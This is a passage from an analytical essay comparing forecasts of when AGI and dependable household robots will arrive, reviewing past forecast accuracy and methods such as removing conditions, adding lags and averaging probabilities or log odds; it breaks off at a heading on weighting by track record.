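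Homes are also harder for robots than the factories in Binder's argument. He estimates that only about a third of the work in a self-expanding industrial economy needs movement and manual dexterity, and more than half needs no body at all, whereas almost every household chore needs hands. A company can also design a new factory around its robots, but household robots have to work in homes that already exist. Binder thinks existing humanoids can physically do many light household tasks, but slowly and clumsily, and he admits that choreographed videos make their reliability hard to judge.

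Regulation could also delay household robots more than factory robots. Binder argues that strict rules can't stop automation for long, because factories and profits will move to more permissive places. But families can't move their homes to another state just to get a robot. A heavy robot could hurt a child by falling on them, however well it reasons, so regulators would have good reason to ask for long trials. Todd adds that a massive public backlash could keep robots out of many uses. AGI might increase buyers' trust because smarter robots would break fewer things, but it might also reduce trust by putting a much more powerful AI, with cameras and arms, in their bedrooms.

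Household robots could also arrive before AGI. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots become as reliable and widely adopted between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's cars were in 2025, while a superhuman coder arrives only in 2032. Binder likewise says that if AGI took until 2036, millions of robots could already be at work by then.

### Why two medians do not settle the order

Better learning methods, cheaper chips and more investment would make both AGI and household robots arrive sooner, and a government-imposed slowdown could delay both.

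In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 2028 (30%), 2032 (40%) or 2040 (30%), and a dependable household robot in 2030 (30%), 2034 (40%) or 2042 (30%). The medians are 2032 for AGI and 2034 for the robot. If the dates are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each pair of dates. Bold marks the pairs in which the robot comes first.

| | Robot in 2030 | Robot in 2034 | Robot in 2042 |
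|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| AGI in 2032 | **12%** | 16% | 12% |
| AGI in 2040 | **9%** | **12%** | 9% |

The chance that the robot comes first is 33%. If the dates instead move together, so that early AGI always means early robots, only three combinations remain: AGI in 2028 and robots in 2030 (30%), 2032 and 2034 (40%), and 2040 and 2042 (30%). Each event has the same probabilities and the same median as before, but the chance that the robot comes first is now zero.

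The medians can even point the wrong way. Suppose there are five equally likely futures:

| Future | AGI | Robot | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2029 | Robot |
| B | 2031 | 2030 | Robot |
| C | 2032 | 2034 | AGI |
| D | 2040 | 2035 | Robot |
| E | 2041 | 2036 | Robot |

The medians are again 2032 for AGI and 2034 for the robot, yet the robot comes first in four futures out of five.

A forecaster can ask whether they would change their robot date if AGI arrived tomorrow. If not, they are treating the two dates as independent. In the first example, AGI arriving in 2028 leaves the robot's median at 2034 if the dates are independent and brings it forward to 2030 if they move together.

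Published medians are also hard to compare because forecasters rarely make them at the same time. In November 2025, Metaculus users had a median of August 2032 for a reliable household robot. That is six months before the median date they gave in June 2026 for the stricter version of AGI, but 21 months after the one they gave in October 2026.

### Forecasting robots "within N years of AGI"

A forecaster who thinks the dates are linked can forecast the gap directly, for example by saying, "If an AI meets LEAP's definition, there is a 70% chance that a robot will pass the Manifold test no later than five years afterwards." The phrase "no later than" means that a robot that arrives before AGI also counts. In the first example, where the dates are independent, the robot has a 67% chance of arriving no later than five years after AGI, but only a 34% chance of arriving after AGI and within five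 years of it.

Turning this into a calendar date also requires a forecast for AGI. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and the 70% applies in those futures. The chance of a robot by the end of 2034 is then at least 35%. If a robot also arrives by then in 20% of the futures where AGI comes later or never, that adds 10 percentage points, for a total of 45%.

Metaculus already forecasts other events this way. In July 2026, the median prediction from 357 forecasters was that the first superintelligent AI would arrive 28 months after weak AGI, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. Nobody seems to have published a similar probability for household robots. Binder comes closest, with an estimate of tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI, but he gives no probability and includes industrial machines in his count.

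Cotra and Lee have both forecast when AI could maintain and expand its own chips, power plants and robots if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. Cotra says Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years, which would leave about 40 years for the physical side. A household robot needs much less, since people would still mine the metal and replace the motors.

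## How accurate have past forecasts of AI and robots been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while robot makers have mostly delivered later than they promised. Both records are short, and many of the people who grade AI forecasts are forecasters themselves. Track records are a fair guide to dates a year or two away, but much less help in choosing between people like Cotra and Lee, whose forecasts are decades apart.

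### Most groups expected too little of AI

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what a leader expected within six months took six to 18 months.

His worst misses were on benchmarks. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

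Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in points when he should have thought about ratios. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives 20% two years later, while doubling it each year gives 40%.

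The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

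Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so a set of questions fixed in advance is a useful check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. These results support Todd's conclusion, including his ranking of the two groups.

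LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizon is a less clear case. The experts estimated 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and AI nearly reached that while the survey was still open. The public's median estimate of 3 hours was already too low by the time the survey closed. But Todd says AI reached three hours in April, presumably because the model existed before METR published its score in May. If so, the panelists were starting from an old figure, and part of the sudden jump came from a delay in measurement.

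The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. Even if each doubling took seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, so all three dates are probably too late. Superforecasters were closer than experts on this question, so Todd's ranking doesn't always hold.

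Forecasters have erred in different directions. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. His own forecast that AI companies' revenue will be $225 billion a year at the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Forecasts for 2025

A different group, the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, did much better. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. The last column shows how often their 80% intervals contained the result, which would be about 80% of the time for a well-calibrated group.

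| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
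| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration, though only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and later ones were about 10% too high.

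The survey's forecasts were least accurate on revenue. Its starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

These enthusiasts expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. At least on benchmarks, then, only some groups of forecasters underestimated AI.

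Eli Lifland, who graded the survey, had a stake in the subject as a co-author of *AI 2027*. He decided how each question resolved and chose the scoring method, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but staff could choose whether to show their names, and those who didn't may have done worse. Most of the questions rest on published numbers, which limits bias but doesn't remove it, because those numbers can change. The OSWorld result, for example, went from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its review.

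### How close was *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project also grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which Todd considers one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The project finds that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 16 months from publication in April 2025 to the grading in August 2026 covered 11 to 14 months of the story, leaving events two to five months behind. The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's year, so they should have expected events to fall somewhat behind it.

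In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the public becoming far more worried about AI than it has.

A percentage of the predicted pace works well for revenue and benchmark scores, but it can't describe an event like the Chinese merger, which may never happen. The group also affected the result by dropping some older predictions from the calculation and lowering its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. The second change made the scenario look less accurate, so the group doesn't seem to have been protecting its record.

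Kokotajlo has used the grading to make a rough forecast. If events continue at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

### What robot companies promised

Tesla introduced Optimus in 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume and showed a working prototype a year later. Two Electrek articles, *Elon Musk delays Tesla Optimus humanoid robot timeline* (2024) and *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026), record most of the promises that followed. The table adds recent promises from 1X and the Chinese car maker XPENG.

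| Promised | What | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Optimus does real work in Tesla factories by the end of 2024 | Missed |
| Spring 2024 | Tesla could sell Optimus to outsiders by the end of 2025 | Missed; now about the end of 2027 |
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 robots working in Tesla factories by 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | Production started in autumn 2026, for Tesla's own use |
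| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, several thousand of them useful | Probably under 1,000 built, none in productive use |
| October 2025 | 1X delivers the first NEO to a customer in 2026 | Apparently not by early November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Tesla starts its production line before the end of 2026 | Met |
| 16 November 2026 | XPENG moves toward mass production of its robot IRON by the end of the year | Moved to 2027 nine days later |

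The number of robots Tesla built in 2025 is uncertain. Fast Company's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* (2026) cites two people in the supply chain who put the number close to 1,000 before production stopped. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) quotes Musk telling investors in January 2026 that "several hundred" were deployed, mainly for learning, but Electrek's account of the same call says he declined to give a number. Whatever the number, Musk concedes in AllMind AI's transcript, *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*, that the factories weren't using Optimus "in a material way".

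His date for sales to outside customers has slipped almost as fast as time has passed. It was about 20 months away in spring 2024 and still about 14 months away in October 2026, so the wait shortened by six months over 30 months. At that rate, the first outside delivery would come in 2032. These are too few dates to extrapolate from, especially now that Tesla has a production line, but every earlier date was wrong.

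Musk has become more cautious about the start of production. That same January he predicted that output would be "agonizingly slow" at first and eventually "insanely fast" (Fortune, 2026). In October he attributed the latest delay to the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

The one promise Tesla kept was to start a production line, and 1X likewise opened its factory. But production targets can also slip at the last moment, as when XPENG postponed mass production of its IRON robot to 2027. Its first robot had come off the new line in September, but the company then began describing its progress as production validation, according to Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026).

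Delivery counts can also overstate how many robots are in use. A robotics executive quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the industry, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

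### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. Many readers at the time thought they were very pessimistic. He has graded them publicly every year since and promised to keep reviewing them until 2050. His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), concludes that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

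Most of his predictions give only an earliest date, so they are wrong only if the technology arrives sooner. He expected robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house no earlier than 2028, and he now doubts that anyone will deploy them this decade. If they arrive in 2060, his prediction will still count as correct. The scorecard is good evidence that technologies rarely arrive before his earliest dates, but it doesn't show that those dates are close. When he predicted that something would happen by a certain date, he was sometimes too early. For example, he expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and he marks that prediction as too optimistic.

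In mid-2026 Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates arrived. Six said that something would happen no earlier than a given date, and these look safe. One of them was that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. The seventh was that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer these flights have paused them. Brooks introduces his spaceflight predictions as correct, then admits he was too optimistic about this one. Grading early is reasonable when the outcome is this clear, but an early grade can't account for a late surprise.

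Brooks's forecasts are hardest to judge when a product resembles something he said would take longer. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to offer one already. Brooks objects that by "driverless" people originally meant cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo uses staff to answer passengers' calls and send the cars commands, and gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

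What happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports him. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and many of them sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Still, a passenger who read "driverless taxi" in 2018 would probably have accepted a car with nobody in the driver's seat as one.

Brooks does count services with remote help when he judges another prediction, that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Counting them makes the prediction easier to prove wrong, but Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026, so this concession doesn't affect his result. He applies the stricter meaning where the looser one would make him wrong. His objection on flying cars is much stronger, because he meant vehicles that drive on roads and also fly, and the electric aircraft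 that companies now promote as flying cars have no wheels.

A scorecard also leaves out whatever the forecaster didn't predict. Brooks made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, and he admits that this growth surprised him. His newest prediction for humanoids is that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, which will be hard to grade because he gives no test for "pathetic".

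### Do AI forecasts run slow and robot forecasts fast?

The records above suggest that robot forecasts have been more over-optimistic than AI forecasts, but they compare different kinds of forecasters. Most of the AI forecasts come from panels and surveys, while most of the robot forecasts come from companies with something to sell. AI company leaders were too optimistic as well. By Todd's rule, what they predicted took one to three times as long as they expected. If Tesla delivers robots to outside customers at the end of 2027, it will have taken 44 months instead of the 20 Musk predicted, or 2.2 times as long, which is within the same range.

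News coverage also skews the record, because reporters are more likely to cover a famous executive's broken promises than a small company that meets a modest target. Other robot forecasts were too cautious. Morgan Stanley more than tripled its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid shipments within six months, and Physical Intelligence's robots soon managed household tasks that Brooks had thought robots could not learn with current methods.

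Some AI forecasts also predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against heavy regulation of AI, quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He was less wrong about the technology, since regulators have now approved many AI systems for reading scans.

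The 2022 tournament avoids much of the selection problem, because the same people answered questions about software and about physical technology. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

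None of those questions was about robots, but a carbon capture plant, like a home robot, is a machine that somebody has to build, pay for and keep running. The tournament suggests that the pattern is real and depends more on the type of event than on whether the subject is AI. People have tended to expect test results too late and physical products in useful service too early. That is a reason to expect impressive demonstrations of home robots sooner than most forecasters do, and dependable products later than their makers do. The revenue figures are an important exception, because AI software became commercially useful faster than even enthusiasts expected.

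### Does a good year make a good AGI date?

Ajeya Cotra's third place in the survey about 2025 is an excellent result, but it isn't much of a reason to prefer her long-range forecasts to Lee's, because people in that survey with early and late dates for human-level machines did about equally well. Their mean scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and +0.059, in a range from about −6 to 2. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median. But the people with later dates were about as accurate, so the same argument would support their dates too.

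The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. Forecasting those risks is different from forecasting when AGI will arrive, but both require extrapolating from the near future to the distant future.

A one-year forecast mostly tests whether somebody can extend a trend. In the tournament, a simple formula that continued each current trend beat the individual forecasters. Such a formula can predict next year's score on RE-Bench, but someone still has to decide what score, if any, would amount to AGI. RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

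A track record helps a reader decide whom to trust when forecasters gave different probabilities to the same event. Suppose a reader in 2022 trusted the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally. The experts gave AI's olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result should move the reader from 50–50 to about 79–21 in the experts' favor. The results on all four AI benchmarks are closer to one surprise than to four, because one wave of better language models probably caused them all. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore greatly overstates the evidence for the experts.

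Longer records would help, but older forecasts concern very different technology. Brooks began working in AI in 1976 and has seen many cycles of excitement and disappointment. In 1998 he used much the same sales pitch for humanoids that companies use today. This history is a reason to be cautious about confident dates, though it can't show whether current methods will stall.

The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts, who have the better record on AI, gave it 9%.

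## How can forecasts of different events be put on one scale?

Most published dates for AGI and home robots are for different events. The best common scale is the probability that a stated event has happened by a stated year. Converting two forecasts to this scale can take up to four steps: removing any conditions attached to them, checking whether one event requires the other, adding an estimated lag, and combining the results. Some forecasts can't be converted.

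### Removing conditions

LEAP's forecast years for AGI assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the overall probability.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation, which assumes that probability builds up at a steady rate between two known points, puts it at about 2057. The overall chance rises by 20 percentage points over those 15 years, so the 10 points needed to reach 50% take seven and a half years. The true median is probably a little earlier, because the chance added per year falls throughout the table, so more than half of the 20 points should come in the first half of the period.

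The later quantiles move much more than the median. By the same method, the overall 25% year is about 2042 and the overall 75% year about 2090, so the 50% interval grows from 26 years to nearly 50. If the experts had given AGI a two-thirds chance instead of 80% but kept the same conditional years, the overall median would have been 2065. If they had given it less than 50%, there would be no overall median before 2100, however early the conditional median was.

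The reasoning so far treats hundreds of panelists as one person. The 80% and the 2050 are the median answers to two separate questions, and they may come from different panelists. An example with three invented forecasters shows what can go wrong.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
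| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median forecaster's overall chance is only 20%. The multiplication would be exact if the people most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest, because then the same person would be in the middle of every column. That seems the more natural pattern, so 40% is probably not far off for LEAP, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

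LEAP's condition, that AGI arrives before 2100, is easy to remove because if AGI doesn't arrive by then, it doesn't arrive before 2050 either. The AI Futures Project's condition, that nobody deliberately slows the work, is harder to remove because AGI could still arrive on time despite a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Removing the condition moves the forecast below 50%, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about the technology.

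### When one event requires another

If event B can't happen without event A, then B can't be more likely than A to have happened by any given year, and B's median date can't be earlier than A's. A careful reading of the two definitions is enough to establish this.

| Event | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of US homes own a humanoid | Makers have delivered humanoids to homes | The robots work unaided |
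| A robot passes the Manifold test | A robot has done chores unaided | Anyone can buy it |
| A robot on sale can change a diaper unaided | A robot has changed a diaper unaided | It can do any other chore |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI that matches top experts at AI research | The public can use it |
| LEAP's AGI | AI that beats most professional programmers at most of their work | An Automated Coder |

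Only some of the four stages of arrival must happen in a fixed order. A robot must work well enough to demonstrate before it can be dependable, and it must be on sale before it can be common, but it could become dependable before or after it goes on sale. A forecast for dependable robots therefore sets no limit on a forecast for common ones, since millions of households might buy robots that still need remote operators. But robots can't be both common and dependable before they are dependable, so anyone who accepts the Metaculus median of August 2032 for a reliable household robot can't put the median for a tenth of homes owning a reliable one any earlier.

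In the last row of the table, LEAP's AGI seems to imply an Automated Coder but doesn't. It has to outdo a very good programmer on only 90% of tasks. If the other 10% were essential, a company would still need its engineers, and LEAP's AGI could exist without an Automated Coder. A system could also satisfy Metaculus's stricter question without satisfying its weaker one. For example, it could assemble the model Ferrari but fail at Montezuma's Revenge, though that seems very unlikely.

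Combining several requirements in one definition also limits the probability that it will be met. Suppose each of the four parts of the stricter question has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. The chance that all four are met is at most 80%. It would be 41% if the parts were independent, and could be as low as 20% if no two parts could fail together. Requiring a single system to meet all four could lower the chance further. A forecaster who gives the robot part 30% can't give the whole question more than 30%, no matter how good language models become.

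Published forecasts don't always pass these tests. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents thought AI was more likely to do every task than to do an AI researcher's job. The AI Futures Project's August figures contain a much smaller reversal. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028, a month before his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher that is supposed to precede it. A month hardly matters, but the two figures probably come from different versions of his forecast, which are easy to mix in a table of milestones.

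Other forecasts seem to contradict each other only because they define AGI differently. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's stricter definition, which requires an AI to pass four tests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of that year's forecasting tournament, reports that superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That forecast was for AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor completely, or to transform the economy as deeply as that would. This is much harder than passing four tests, so a lower probability by a later date is consistent with the first forecast.

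The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that, by 2070, the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. If growth that fast would require AGI, dividing the 3.8% by their 13% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about a 29% chance of such growth by 2070 if AGI arrives by then. The growth question didn't specify a cause, though, so some of the 3.8% might belong to futures without AGI, which would make the 29% slightly too high.

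Forecasts from different people can contradict each other even when each is coherent on its own. Metaculus users expected more humanoids to be sold for housework by the end of 2030 than Bank of America expected makers to ship for all purposes, so the two forecasts can't both be right.

### Adding a lag

Implication only limits when the second event can happen. To get an actual date, someone has to estimate how long after the first event it will come.

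In late October 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027. In July, their median for the lag from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two gives January 2030 for superintelligence. But the range for the lag was about 8 to 117 months, so even if weak AGI arrived on its median date, that range would put superintelligence anywhere from May 2028 to June 2037. The date of weak AGI is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

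In an invented forecast, a dependable home robot arrives in 2029 (25%), 2033 (50%) or 2039 (25%), and a tenth of US homes own one 8 years (25%), 12 years (50%) or 20 years (25%) later. If the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, the three dates and three lags give nine possible combinations, whose probabilities are rounded.

| | 8 years later | 12 years later | 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
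| Robot in 2029 | 2037 (6%) | 2041 (13%) | 2049 (6%) |
| Robot in 2033 | 2041 (13%) | 2045 (25%) | 2053 (13%) |
| Robot in 2039 | 2047 (6%) | 2051 (13%) | 2059 (6%) |

The median is 2045, the same year you get by adding 12 to 2033. But a fixed 12-year lag gives a range of 2041 to 2051, while the uncertain lag gives 2037 to 2059, widening the range from 10 years to 22. Adding 12 years to every date therefore gives the right median but far too narrow a range.

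The range of outcomes also depends on whether the lag is related to the arrival date. If something such as cheap parts makes robots both arrive early and spread fast, the extreme combinations become more likely, and 2037 and 2059 each have a 25% chance. But later robots might instead spread faster, because those arriving in 2039 could use factories and repair shops already built for industrial robots, while those arriving in 2029 would have to wait for both. In the extreme case, every outcome falls between 2045 and 2049. A forecaster who adds a lag should therefore say which relationship they assume, because few things affect the range more.

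A lag estimated by one forecaster may also be wrong for another. In August, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in 14 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about 13 months after that. Suppose a sceptic expects the Automated Coder in ten years. Adding Kokotajlo's 13 months would assume that the sceptic expects progress after that point to be as fast as Kokotajlo does. Stretching the lag in proportion would make it more than nine years, which is probably too long, because an Automated Coder would speed up the remaining research even on the sceptic's timeline. Without asking the sceptic, an outsider can say little more than that the lag is somewhere between one and nine years.

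### Combining forecasts of the same event

Combining two forecasts can make sense once they are for the same event. If one forecast gives the date robots go on sale and another gives the date they are in most homes, the average is not a forecast of either event.

It is sometimes unclear whether two survey questions describe the same event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey's answers about automating all tasks with its answers about automating all occupations, and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if the questions are two wordings of one event, but if respondents understood them as different events, the pooled distribution is not a forecast of either.

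Suppose two forecasters agree on a definition of AGI, but one's median arrival year is 2030 and the other's is 2060.

| By the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 28% | 19% |
| 2035 | 75% | 10% | 43% | 37% |
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 2050 | 97% | 35% | 66% | 81% |
| 2060 | 99% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

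The simplest method is to average the medians, which gives 2045. It ignores the rest of each forecast, and it fails if a forecaster thinks AGI will probably never come.

Averaging the forecasters' probabilities year by year gives a median of about 2038. The early forecaster makes the median earlier because they are much surer of their date than the late forecaster is.

The log-odds method turns each probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For the event happening by 2040, the early forecaster's odds are 9 to 1 in favor and the late forecaster's are 1 to 4. The combined odds are the square root of 9 × ¼, which is 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. This method also puts the median at about 2038.

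Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give matching medians but different distributions. Averaging probabilities gives a 50% interval that starts before 2030 and runs past 2060, while averaging log odds gives one from roughly 2032 to 2047. Averaging log odds also gives a 21% chance that AGI arrives from 2041 to 2050, which is higher than both the early forecaster's 7% and the late forecaster's 15%.

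Whether this is a fault depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one camp is convinced that current methods will scale to AGI and the other is convinced they won't, then one camp is more or less right and the truth probably isn't in between. Averaging probabilities suits this case because it keeps both possibilities open. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar problem, in which one expert gives an event 1%, another gives it 10%, and the reader has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

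The argument for log odds is that they measure evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis by Eric Neyman, illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees the monster. Each is then almost sure that the monster isn't under the bed they checked, and considers the other two beds equally likely. Averaging their probabilities gives only a 50% chance that the monster is under the third bed, while the log-odds method gives about 95%, which is much closer to what the experts know together. According to the thesis, the log-odds method has also typically done better than averaging probabilities on real forecasting data.

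Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight, which is justified only when the forecasters have strong evidence. If one person gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it 0.01%, averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1%. The second person practically has a veto, though nobody has direct evidence about when AGI will arrive. The result also depends on how the timeline is divided. Applying the log-odds method to all six periods in the example at once (up to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and so on, with everything after 2060 as the last) gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance instead of 19%. Averaging probabilities gives 28% either way. When groups of forecasters disagree by decades, averaging probabilities is probably the better default.

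LEAP and Metaculus mostly publish group medians, which can shift sharply when forecasters split into two camps. If five people say 2030 and four say 2060, the median is 2030, but if one of the five switches to 2060, the median becomes 2060. The median probabilities of alternative outcomes also needn't add up to 100%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the superforecasters' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress add up to 96.5%.

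### Shared evidence

Agreement between two forecasters can justify more confidence than either has alone if they relied on different evidence. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one flip, which came up heads, and reasonably gives a probability of two thirds. The combined forecast should stay at two thirds if they saw the same flip, but rise to three quarters if they saw different flips, because the coin has then come up heads twice.

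Extremizing means moving a combined forecast further from the starting point to allow for separate evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an older paper's example, in which every forecaster says 60% based on different information, so anyone who knew this could be much more confident than 60%. If ten such forecasters started from even odds and had fully independent evidence, their combined evidence would justify a forecast of 98%.

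AGI forecasters mostly share the same evidence, since they read the same METR charts, try the same models and read each other's posts. Extremizing also requires a starting point, the probability before anyone looked at the evidence, and nobody knows what that should be for AGI. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30% for some year. If the starting point was 10%, both found reasons to go up, and the combined answer is 62%. If it was 50%, both found reasons to go down, and the combined answer is 16%. Extremizing can move the forecast this far in either direction, so it shouldn't be done without a good argument for the starting point.

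### Weighting by track record

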